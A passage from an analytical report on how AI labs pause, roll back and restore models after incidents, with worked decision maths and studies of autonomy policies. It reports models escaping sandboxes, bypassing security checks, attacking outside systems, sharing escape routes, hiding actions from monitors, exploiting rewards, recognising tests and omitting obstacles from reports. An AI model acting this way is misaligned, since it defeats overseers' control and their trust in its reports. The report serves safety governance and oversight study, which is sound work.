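OpenAI also changed its launch rules so that behavioural problems, such as sycophancy or unreliability, can now block a release even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results are good. It promised to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These rules apply to later updates. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o before sycophancy tests were part of the launch process, so presumably that version's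 record with users was enough.

OpenAI rolled back the GPT-4o update quickly even though ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. But those users received a familiar substitute, and OpenAI lost little by withdrawing the update. O'Brien and colleagues cite two earlier chatbots that were withdrawn entirely, Microsoft's Tay after 16 hours and Meta's Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on them. None of the three cases shows whether a company would withdraw a widely used model as quickly if it had no replacement. The evidence on GPT-4o also comes from OpenAI's own account, which gives no figures for how often the faulty version flattered users or how much harm it did.

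### False alarms and missed incidents

OpenAI could have acted before Sunday, but a company that reverses an update at the first complaint will reverse many good ones. Let K be the loss a correction causes, H the harm it would prevent if the incident is real, and p the probability that the incident is real. The correction is worth making when p × H is greater than K, so the threshold for acting should be p = K/H.

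Suppose, with invented figures, that an incident would do 1,000 units of harm if it is real, and let p be the probability that it is. A filter has a downside equal to 1 unit of harm and prevents 100 units if the incident is real, so it is worthwhile once p exceeds 1 per cent. A shutdown has a downside of 100 units and prevents all 1,000, so it becomes better than the filter when 1,000p − 100 exceeds 100p − 1, which happens when p exceeds 11 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues likewise recommend a low threshold for gentle responses and a high one for shutdown, but they warn that too high a threshold could also lead to catastrophe.

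Under this calculation, popular systems should have a higher trigger for withdrawal only if the cost of withdrawal (K) grows faster with use than the harm a faulty system does (H). More users raise both K and H, and if both double, the trigger stays the same.

Triggers are less reliable when incidents are rare. Suppose that 10 of a million conversations a day are dangerous, and that a monitor catches 9 of them but also flags 0.05 per cent of the harmless ones. It will produce about 500 false alarms a day, so an alert has less than a 2 per cent chance of being correct. An alert like this would justify the filter in the example above but not the shutdown, at least until an analyst has examined it. Analysts who see hundreds of false alarms may stop treating alerts as urgent, a problem known as alert fatigue.

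Giving more people the power to stop a system reduces missed incidents but increases false alarms. If three people each miss a real incident 20 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.8 per cent of the time. But if each would stop a harmless system 5 per cent of the time, at least one will stop it about 14 per cent of the time.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, measured such errors in a robot simulator. They repeatedly retrained the software that controls a two-armed robot as it tries to put a peg in a hole. Each run had 13 rounds of training, and in three of them the team replaced the new version with one it had damaged by adding random noise. Four runs under each rule gave twelve damaged versions per rule:

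| Rule for new versions | Damaged versions caught | Average change in reward when a damaged version arrived | Undamaged versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install every version | none | −14.5% | all installed |
| Install only if reward in a separate test is within 10% of the old version's | 12 of 12, before installation | +1.0% | 22.5% rejected |
| Install every version, then restore the old one if reward falls more than 15% | 9 of 12, after installation | −17.6% | no false triggers |

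The perfect score for testing first is limited evidence, because the team had made the damage large enough for the test to detect. Some rejections of undamaged versions were justified, since ordinary training can also make a robot worse. The rejection rate ranged from 0 to 50 per cent between runs. All three damaged versions that the rollback rule missed came from the same run, so the result is better treated as coming from four runs than from twelve independent trials.

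Under the first rule, reward recovered in 11 of the 12 cases after an average of 0.9 more rounds of training, without any rollback of the installed version. The average recovery time was the same under the rollback rule, so the experiment gives no evidence that rollback restored performance faster than further training did. However, random noise may be unusually easy to train away. Also, under all three rules, a built-in routine could still undo the retraining of an individual skill if that skill's reward fell.

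The team then tested the rollback trigger on different levels of damage, with twelve trials for each. The four mildest levels never set it off, although one version lost 13.6 per cent of its reward. The next level set it off in 5 trials and the strongest in 11. Undamaged versions never set it off, but by the formula for clean records in the previous section, zero false alarms in twelve independent trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 22 per cent.

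This trigger could also miss a slow decline, because it compares reward with the median of the last three rounds. If each version were 5 per cent worse than the one before, the measured drop would stay just under 10 per cent, and after ten rounds the robot would have lost 40 per cent of its reward without a rollback. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes comparing each new version with a fixed reference version on important abilities. Whenever the developer replaces the reference, a separate test limits how much worse the new one may be. With a tolerance of 5 points for each version and 2 points for each of three replacements, the total permitted loss is 5 + 3 × 2, or 11 points. Lonkar proves this bound but has not tested the method on a working agent.

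### Why rollback does not restore the earlier situation

To roll back, a company needs a surviving copy of the old version and enough computers to run it for everyone. If it moves users over gradually, it must run both versions at once. OpenAI's rollback took 24 hours, which it says it needed to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. It does not mention computing capacity as a reason.

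The old version may have the same fault. In the fictional overnight incident, the company refuses to restore any earlier models until it has checked whether they could also hijack customers' requests.

An agent's behaviour depends on much more than its model. Lonkar says a recovery package may need to contain the previous configuration, the versions of the agent's tools, the settings that direct requests to one version or another, and information on whether the old version can read the current memory. If an update has changed how the agent stores its memories, engineers may have to restore an earlier copy, and the agent then loses what it has recorded since. Lonkar therefore recommends testing the rollback procedure in advance. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, similarly recommends that incident teams examine an AI system's data, prompts, information sources,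 permissions and decision-making authority as well as its model. It also recommends that they preserve evidence and be able to continue the service by hand.

Customers also adapt their own software to a new version. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a company that reduces how much text its model can process at once, which breaks any application whose prompts exceed the new limit. The surroundings can change too. Qin and colleagues point out in their study of robot skills that restoring an ordinary program brings back a state known to work, but a learned skill may have worked well only in the conditions in which the robot trained.

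Restoring an agent's old settings also does not undo its past actions, such as sending an email or making a payment. Lonkar recommends compensating actions, such as a second transaction that reverses the first, and stricter controls on actions that cannot be reversed. *AIR* (2026) describes a way to build incident response into the agent, so that it detects and contains harm, repairs what it can and adds a rule to prevent a repeat. When the researchers removed the structured repair steps and left the agent to find its own remedy, repairs succeeded much less often. Checks for harm take time, so the paper suggests running them only after risky steps, such as commands that delete files. *AI Debris* (2026) recommends that, even after a full shutdown, organisations put a named person in charge of the remaining risks, repair damaged data and retrain staff.

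*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a second simulation study from the same research group, measured how often rollback works after conditions have changed. A simulated robot arm received upgraded skills for grasping, aligning and placing objects, then faced sensor noise, a shifted distribution of objects, delayed motors, or all three. In five runs of 48 attempts each, rollback restored a safe, working state 79.6 per cent of the time, with little difference between the types of disturbance. The rest failed even though the old version was available and no outside customer depended on the new one.

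Part of the protection came from checking before each upgrade that the robot could still roll back afterwards. The team estimates that the success rate would have been 58.3 per cent without this check, a figure it calculated from existing records rather than by rerunning the experiment. The paper gives the example of an upgraded grasping skill that no longer checks the gripper's alignment. Every movement still complies with the safety rules, but the rollback procedure relied on the alignment check. An upgrade can thus make its own reversal harder, and a company may not notice until it needs to roll back. The 79.6 per cent comes from a prototype under disturbances that the researchers chose, so it should not be read as an estimate for commercial robots or chatbots.

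### Models that nobody can recall

O'Brien and colleagues limit their framework to models that people reach through a service the developer controls. They consider restrictions "largely unenforceable" once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone with a copy can also remove the model's safeguards. Theft of the weights has the same effect, as would a model copying itself to other computers, which they describe as hypothetical. They acknowledge good reasons for open access, including wider research on a model's risks and benefits, and suggest looking for other ways to get the benefits of open access.

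Cloud companies could still restrict some uses of an open model. Running a large model for many people usually requires a data centre, and the company that owns it could cut off a harmful customer. Investigators would first have to trace the misuse to that company and customer. This could reduce harmful use, but it would not recall the model, because cloud companies do not control copies on private machines.

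When one company loses control of its model, another may have to withdraw its own. In a third invented case, somebody leaks the weights of a powerful model, and attackers use it to write prompts that get past the filters on a competitor's stronger model. The competitor cannot fix its filters fast enough, so it closes its model to everyone, even to trusted customers, as the attackers might hack their accounts. The leaked model remains in circulation, and the competitor reopens its own only after it has used a copy of the leaked one to train better defences and has tested them.

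## How a laboratory decides to restore what it paused

A company that cuts a system's scope after an incident usually wants new evidence before restoring it. But a system with few users produces little evidence, so the cut itself can delay the restoration. An example with invented figures separates this delay from the delay justified by the incident.

### When a rollback starves the decision of data

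A company uses a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe beliefs about an unknown proportion, to express its uncertainty about the share of sessions in which its agent fails seriously. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b). Each session with a serious failure adds 1 to a, and each session without one adds 1 to b. The company starts from Beta(1, 999), which has a mean of 1 in 1,000, and allows the agent's scope to grow once the mean is at most 1 in 5,000.

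After n clean sessions the mean is 1/(1,000 + n), so the company needs 4,000 of them to reach 1 in 5,000. If the next session ends in a serious failure, the distribution becomes Beta(2, 4999) and its mean rises from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 2,500. After m more clean sessions the mean is 2/(5,001 + m), which falls back to 1 in 5,000 when m reaches 4,999.

Observing the required 5,000 sessions takes 5 days if the agent still handles 1,000 a day, but 500 days if the company has cut it back to 10 a day. The first 5 days are a response to the failure, which was evidence against the agent, while the other 495 arise only because the rollback left the company with so few sessions to observe.

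The formula gives a mean of 1 in 5,000 for one failure and 8,999 clean sessions, in any order. But the order affects how long an agent takes to qualify, because sessions accumulate a hundred times more slowly after the rollback. An agent that fails in its first session and then drops to 10 sessions a day needs 900 days to qualify, while one that fails after 4,000 clean sessions needs about 504 days in total.

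Going slowly does not reduce the number of risky sessions either, because the company needs 4,999 at any speed. It only gives the company more time to react between failures. The company's own estimate implies a 25 per cent chance of getting through that many sessions without another failure, so waiting is a poor plan unless somebody also repairs the agent. If the company treats the repaired agent as new and starts again from Beta(1, 999), it needs 4,000 clean sessions, which still takes 400 days at the reduced volume.

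Simulated sessions can make up for a shortage of real ones. Suppose the company adds 1,000 simulated sessions a day. If it counts each as a tenth of a real session, the 500 days fall to 46, and if it counts them in full, they fall to 5. The length of the pause then depends mostly on how far the company trusts its simulations, which are its only evidence after a complete shutdown.

### OpenAI's long-running model

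Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. The company had built the model to work alone for very long periods and had let its own staff use it in a limited, monitored way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how this use exposed failures that the company's evaluations had missed, and how the company paused and then restored access.

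Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the contest rules asked for a public submission, and the model followed those. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it from publishing anything outside, and then submitted its entry. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but no pause could undo the disclosure because other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record submissions cite it.

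In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. It got around a security check that had blocked it. OpenAI's controls mostly evaluated one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the result.

After these incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new evaluations from the failures. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the model to remember them better. A new monitor checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user reviews it, and the user can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Users can also see more clearly what the model did during a session.

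To test the monitoring, OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved and ran the model again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited internal access. It had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards when it published its account several weeks later, on 20 July.

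Access therefore returned to a limited group inside the company, as before, but with less freedom for the model. OpenAI describes the first version of the safeguards as deliberately conservative and has since tuned them to interrupt less often, so the model gradually regained some of that freedom after the formal reinstatement. The clean weeks are encouraging but hard to weigh without a count of sessions. If there were 300 independent sessions, for example, the 3/n bound from the section on staged rollout would still allow a serious failure in up to 1 in 100.

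### Replaying past failures

Replay is an efficient way to test a safeguard against rare failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 2,500 sessions, an agent limited to 10 sessions a day would fail about once in 250 days. A replay starts from a situation where the failure has already happened, so a team may see it again within hours.

However, even a perfect score on a small set of cases is weak evidence that a safeguard works. If a monitor catches 10 failures out of 10, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. OpenAI gives neither the number of cases it replayed nor the share that the safeguards caught. It also acknowledges that the model does not always repeat the same action, partly because of chance and partly because the reconstructed environment is imperfect. A replay in which the model behaves well does not test whether the safeguard would have caught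 the original failure.

A single replay of an incident can make a model look safe or dangerous by chance. Anthropic encountered this problem when it investigated four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one, an internal research model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. But when researchers repeatedly restarted the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most runs.

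Severity is also a matter of judgement. One of the misses that OpenAI called minor was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. In another, the model searched other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to reach some that belonged to its user's colleagues. One could rate such cases by the damage they did, which was slight, or by what the model attempted, as an outside reviewer might have done.

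The greatest weakness is that a replay covers only known failures. Let s be the share of future failures that resemble past ones, c₁ the probability that the safeguards catch those, and c₂ the probability that they catch the rest. Overall, they catch

s × c₁ + (1 − s) × c₂

of future failures. If s is a half, c₁ is 95 per cent and c₂ is 20 per cent, the total is only 57.5 per cent. Replaying old cases measures c₁. A company that also uses those cases to build the repair will tend to get a flattering score even for c₁. OpenAI did find that improving results on the evaluations it built from incidents led to safer behaviour in real use, which suggests that the repair worked on more than the original cases, but it gives no figures.

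OpenAI's repair after an incident in its cybersecurity evaluations, for example, was too narrow. In early July, agents in these evaluations had found ways to reach the internet and were sharing them on an improvised message board. According to OpenAI, their activity eventually caused an outage in an internal software service. The security team blocked one known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board as well. The evaluations then resumed. The repair dealt with the outage but not with the wider problem of agents looking for ways out and sharing them. Later that month, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

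Replaying incidents can also expose a bad safeguard before anyone relies on it. Anthropic tested its new monitors on its own incidents and found that those that can block actions in real time worked reliably. Another type, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious case. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat them as simulated too. Anthropic has added the known incidents to its pre-release tests, but expects that other gaps remain.

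A broader test would include ordinary work as well as past failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecasts misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment on internal traffic from Codex, its coding tool. Testing on ordinary tasks can also show how often a safeguard interrupts harmless work, which testing only on past failures cannot.

### OpenAI's August pause

The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to pause much more than the evaluation in which it happened. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused use of its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with possible internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports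 that work on products for customers continued. The pause therefore mostly affected researchers.

OpenAI restored a limited, more secure way to run code fairly quickly. It then examined each research workload separately. Some resumed under the new controls, while others had to wait until engineers moved them to better-protected environments. Safety and alignment research moved first, which makes sense if the company needs that research to decide what else may resume.

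When OpenAI described all this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted that run on 28 August but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold, so it did not simply restore runs from smallest to largest.

OpenAI's conditions for resuming included stronger isolation for untrusted code, network controls that a single break-in should not defeat, and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI did not publish a threshold for that evidence, so outsiders cannot check how far a run exceeded it or whether it was the same for every run.

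A new monitoring rule also makes pausing the default in cases of doubt. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Monitoring requires roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. If both draw on the same fixed supply, the models can do about 17 per cent less work than before, even after every workload has returned.

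OpenAI imposed the August restrictions partly because of the attack and partly because it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in its coming model Astra, which had played no part in the attack. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 already required safeguards during development at that level, whether or not the company planned a release, so OpenAI might have restricted work on Astra without any incident. The attack, by contrast, was a reason to restrict every model that ran in the research environment, because it was evidence that the environment could not contain capable agents.

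Under the framework, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee provides oversight. The final decision at OpenAI belonged to people who also stood to lose from a delay, whereas outside regulators took part in the decision to restart the vaccine trials described in the previous section.

OpenAI used the July attack to test its confidence in two ways. From retrospective tests, it concluded that the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the incident, which suggests that it failed to apply existing protections in research. It also gave models the hardest tasks from the original evaluation and added bait: surrounding security systems that they could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, took the bait in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra in none. Astra's result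 is reassuring about this bait, but the test has the same limit as a replay.

Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner saw the pause as a positive sign. She argued that pacing AI development means giving laboratories "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not imposing a fixed delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which quotes her, cautions that nothing guarantees OpenAI or Anthropic will take enough time, particularly under market pressure. Her distinction fits OpenAI's August decisions. Headlines focused on the two-week pause, but the largest run was held longer while it waited for new requirements.

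### Anthropic's partial return

Anthropic also restricted parts of its research after its models had reached outside systems. On 30 July it reported three such incidents, and on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another from its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what had resumed by 31 August:

| Activity with unreleased models | Pause | Situation on 31 August |
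|---|---|---|
| Internal cybersecurity evaluations | Brief | Running again, with stronger isolation and a classifier that blocks escape attempts |
| Cybersecurity evaluations by outside partners | Until Anthropic had set new rules | Running again under those rules |
| Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | Most reinforcement learning running again; some environments awaiting manual review or an updated classifier |

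The new rules for partners disable internet access by default. Before a run, partners should check that the task has a solution and let the model search the sandbox for weaknesses under close supervision. They must also state which targets and actions are within scope, and stop the exercise if the model goes beyond them. The evaluations resumed with fewer permissions, but evaluators could still use models without the normal safeguards against hacking because they need to measure what a model can do.

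Anthropic had already used item-by-item reinstatement that year. In February, it rolled back three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to exploit its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. These environments give a model tasks and rewards, and a faulty one can teach it to cheat. Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments it was using and reinstated them only after repair. Every repaired environment needed a new certification before it could enter another training run.

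Later research by Anthropic supports this caution. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Some faulty environments stayed in use despite the certification process, because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives.

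The cybersecurity evaluations resumed before any outside investigation was complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later agreed to an independent review lasting at least eight weeks. While preparing transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic had found some that its first search missed, which revealed a fourth incident, from January. The company then screened roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

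Anthropic also changed its diagnosis. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. It later concluded that the models had been biased towards that belief and had acted recklessly. In a reproduction of the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models still did so about 30 per cent of the time, although Anthropic is unsure how well a simulation predicts real behaviour.

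The decision to restore access depended mainly on better containment. If it had depended on the models' restraint, a failure rate of 30 per cent would have counted against it. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. The revised diagnosis therefore makes the classifier and the isolation more important, but it does not make the resumption a mistake.

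### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September, about three weeks after restarting its largest run, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. A research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company said it had contained the incident, but the controls it had introduced in August had not closed every route.

During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that laboratories should have to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, meaning a complete argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework for it.

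Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had first set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting configuration errors and previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI then repaired. Such testing avoids the shortage of data in the Beta example, because a company can run thousands of escape attempts while ordinary training is paused. However, it provides evidence about how secure the restrictions are, and much less about how often a model would try to escape them during normal work.

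According to OpenAI's statement in The Tribune, the tests had found no way for agents to get online both easily and unnoticed. This standard allows difficult routes, and easy ones that the monitors would notice, so it depends on the monitors working. On 22 October, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified this.

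Training resumed in October, but without internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes building an "offline world" for research models, and on 18 November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still listed sandboxed environments as the protection during research. Training volume may have recovered completely, but the models had fewer permissions than before.

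The second pause was slightly shorter than the first, even though a repeat incident might have called for more caution. Engineers may have worked faster because they had done much of the work in August, or OpenAI may have considered the new incident less serious. Either way, the pauses support only part of the "fast out, slow back" pattern, because the conditions became stricter each time but most training resumed within weeks. Customers kept their products throughout, so the episodes also do not show how quickly the company would restore a public service.

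### The version that never returned

OpenAI made a different decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had planned to release. On 28 September, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company would not release it because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had fallen short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it reported its work to users. These were faults in the model's behaviour, so stronger isolation of the training environment could not fix them.

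The update had never reached the public, so this was a failed gate rather than a rollback. On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, instead of reopening the gate for the same version (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covers both decisions). Customers waited about seven weeks longer for an update and received a different model. Anyone who tracked only the name Astra would see a delay and miss the permanent withdrawal of the earlier version.

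It is unclear how fully the successor solved the original problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates it similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had disappointed. The new model may still be better than the shelved GPT-6.1, because the card compares it with the older GPT-6. Readers would need GPT-6.1's results on the same tests to tell whether the model had improved or OpenAI had lowered its standard.

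The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested, and that in some tests it is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi argues that similar alignment scores therefore represent a setback, because the scores have become less reliable. Monitors can still catch some sabotage and escape attempts when they see both the reasoning and the actions. But OpenAI relied on monitoring both when it restored the long-running model and when it resumed training in October. The same evidence would be weaker grounds for such decisions if a later model can hide more from the monitor.

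## Rules that grant authority slowly and withdraw it quickly

OpenAI and Anthropic decided case by case when to resume the systems they had paused. For AI agents that do routine work inside a company, some designers prefer to set a rule in advance that raises or lowers an agent's permission to act alone as its record changes. Many of these rules deliberately build in hysteresis, so that an agent can lose its permission after one bad result but needs a run of good results, and often a person's approval, to regain it.

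### Levels of autonomy

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can do from what an organisation allows it to do, and divides permission into five levels. At the lowest level, the agent works only when a person calls on it. At the middle level, it carries out multi-step tasks under supervision, and people can interrupt it and reverse its actions. At the highest level, it acts on its own within authorised limits.

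Rules for moving between levels usually form a state machine, in which the agent is always at exactly one level and fixed conditions trigger each move. In the common design, the agent moves up one level after it has performed well for some time and a person has approved the promotion. It moves down automatically when its errors exceed a limit.

The argument for treating promotion and demotion differently is that mistakes can do more harm when an agent has more authority. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, says that an agent limited to giving advice mostly wastes people's time when it is wrong, while one with wide powers can make unsafe changes and delay their reversal. The survey presents this as a qualitative rule, not a measurement.

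### Ten readings under three rules

An invented example shows what such a rule gains and loses. An agent receives a readiness score after each day's work. On some days it is safe to leave alone and on others it is not, but the company sees only the score, which is noisy. Three possible rules decide whether the agent acts alone or has to ask first:

- **Single threshold:** it acts alone whenever the score is at least 0.60.
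- **Wide band:** it gains permission at 0.70 and loses it below 0.50.
- **Strict return:** it gains permission at 0.70 and loses it below 0.60.

Under each rule, the agent starts with permission to act alone.

| Day | Score | Safe alone? | Single threshold | Wide band | Strict return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | yes | alone | alone | alone |
| 2 | 0.57 | yes | asks | alone | asks |
| 3 | 0.66 | yes | alone | alone | asks |
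| 4 | 0.58 | yes | asks | alone | asks |
| 5 | 0.55 | no | asks | alone | asks |
| 6 | 0.62 | no | alone | alone | asks |
| 7 | 0.45 | no | asks | asks | asks |
| 8 | 0.63 | yes | alone | asks | asks |
| 9 | 0.66 | yes | alone | asks | asks |
| 10 | 0.72 | yes | alone | alone | alone |
| Changes of level | | | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Days with too much authority | | | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Days with too little authority | | | 2 | 2 | 5 |

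Both rules with two thresholds avoid most of the switching. Compared with the single threshold, the wide band saves four changes of level but adds one day of excess authority, so it is worth using only if such a day does less harm than four changes. The strict return avoids excess authority altogether but has three more days of unnecessary asking than the wide band. It is better than the wide band if a day of too much authority is worse than one and a half days of too little. That is plausible for an agent that can delete a database, but less so for one that sorts support tickets.

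### The Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, specify a rule of this family completely and measure how it behaves. Their policy, TRAP, combines three readings between 0 and 1 into a readiness score:

g = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

Cut points at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 divide the scores into six bands, which correspond to levels 0 to 5. The agent starts at the level that matches its first score, with a counter at zero. At each new reading, the policy applies the first of these rules that fits:

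1. **Restrict.** If the score has fallen by more than 0.10 since the last reading, the agent moves to the level that matches the new score, unless its present level is already lower. The counter returns to zero.
2. **Escalate.** If the score is at least 0.05 above the upper edge of the present level, the counter rises by one. When it reaches three, the agent moves up one level and the counter returns to zero.
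3. **Hold.** In all other cases the level stays the same and the counter returns to zero.

An agent with trust of 0.70, stability of 0.75 and risk of 0.20 has a score of 0.535 and starts at level 3. After an incident, those values change to 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70, so the score falls to 0.24 and the agent drops to level 1 at once. All three values then return to exactly what they were. After three readings the agent rises to level 2, but it never gets back to level 3, because that takes a score of 0.55 and its score is again 0.535. An identical agent that never had the bad reading stays at level 3.

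An earlier study by part of the same team found even larger gaps. Agents with identical current readings could be at levels 0 and 3, depending on their histories. But that comparison covers only a single moment. If the readings stay at 0.536, the score in the team's example, the rule raises the lower agent to level 2 within six readings and keeps it there. So two of the three levels of difference are due to slow return, and only one is due to hysteresis.

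#### Simulations with a sudden failure

Shihab and colleagues tested TRAP on 100 artificial histories of 100 readings each. Conditions are stable for the first 40 readings, then trust and stability drop and risk jumps. The agent begins to recover at reading 60. The researchers compared TRAP with four other policies on the same histories. A static policy never changes the level. A symmetric policy moves up or down one level at a time, in either case only after three consecutive readings beyond a margin. The other two apply TRAP's rules to trust alone or to risk alone.

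| Policy | Readings before first cut | Readings from start of recovery to first promotion | Recovery promotions with trust below 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | never cuts | never promotes | none |
| Trust only | 0 | 15.1 | 51% |
| Risk only | 0 | 2.3 | 80% |
| Symmetric | 2 | 17.1 | 48% |
| TRAP | 0 | 10.7 | 56% |

TRAP cut authority as soon as conditions worsened, while the symmetric policy started cutting it two readings later. The policy based only on risk recovered fastest, but it made 24 per cent of its promotions while conditions were still bad.

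TRAP promoted agents sooner than the symmetric policy did, although it is meant to restore authority cautiously. The difference came from only 34 of 99 comparable histories. In the other 65, both policies promoted at the same time. The difference probably arose because TRAP drops an agent straight to the level that matches its score, from which the next step up is often close. The symmetric policy can leave the agent on a higher level, where promotion takes a higher score. The measure also stops at the first promotion, so it does not show when an agent regains its original level.

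The team then varied the settings one at a time. Raising the promotion margin from 0.03 to 0.07 lengthened the wait for the first promotion from 9.2 to 12.6 readings, and requiring four good readings instead of two lengthened it from 9.5 to 11.7. With different weights in the score, the wait ranged from 10.0 to 12.6 readings, with no clear trend. Changing the size of the drop that triggers a cut from 0.05 to 0.15 affected neither recovery nor the speed of the cut. The simulated failure was large enough to trigger a cut immediately at every setting, so the experiment doesn't help in choosing that limit.

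#### A slow decline

TRAP lowers an agent's level only when the score falls by more than 0.10 in one step. An agent at level 4 would therefore keep its authority even if its score fell from 0.72 to zero in eight steps of 0.09. Qin and colleagues' rollback trigger for robots had a similar weakness.

Shihab and colleagues confirmed this in a further experiment, in which they spread the same deterioration over 5, 10 or 20 readings. They counted how many of the 20 readings before recovery an agent spent at a higher level than its score supported:

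| Policy | Sudden failure | Over 5 readings | Over 10 readings | Over 20 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 19.9 | 19.1 | 17.9 | 15.4 |
| Symmetric | 9.8 | 10.1 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| TRAP | 0.8 | 18.9 | 18.2 | 15.9 |

With the 5-reading decline, TRAP cut authority in only 4 of 100 histories, the ones where one drop still exceeded the limit. It never cut authority with the longer declines. Over 20 readings, it did slightly worse than the policy that never changes anything, because it had promoted a few agents just before the decline began.

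Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger based on the score itself, but they have not tested one. For example, it could cut authority whenever the score is more than 0.05 below the lower edge of the agent's level. A developer who adopts TRAP as published would have good protection against sudden failures but almost none against gradual ones.

Even the favourable results come from artificial data. No real agent took part, the levels carry no actual permissions, and the team reused weights and thresholds from its earlier work without calibrating them. The team also measured excess authority against the readiness score, so the count cannot reveal errors in the score itself. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes using named states, such as normal, restricted and quarantined, instead of opaque trust scores. An agent would move between states when specific events occur, such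 as repeated refusals by the permission system or a failed integrity check. Operators could then see why an agent lost authority, although somebody would still have to choose the events.

### Authority by skill and by category of task

TRAP takes its readings as given and assigns one level to the whole agent. Two other designs use evidence from actual work and keep a separate level for each kind of work.

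Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, describe an agent that learns a professional's methods and earns autonomy one skill at a time. For each skill, it first only observes. It then drafts in isolation, later submits outputs for approval, and finally works alone under monitoring. After the observation stage, a skill moves up only if four conditions hold:

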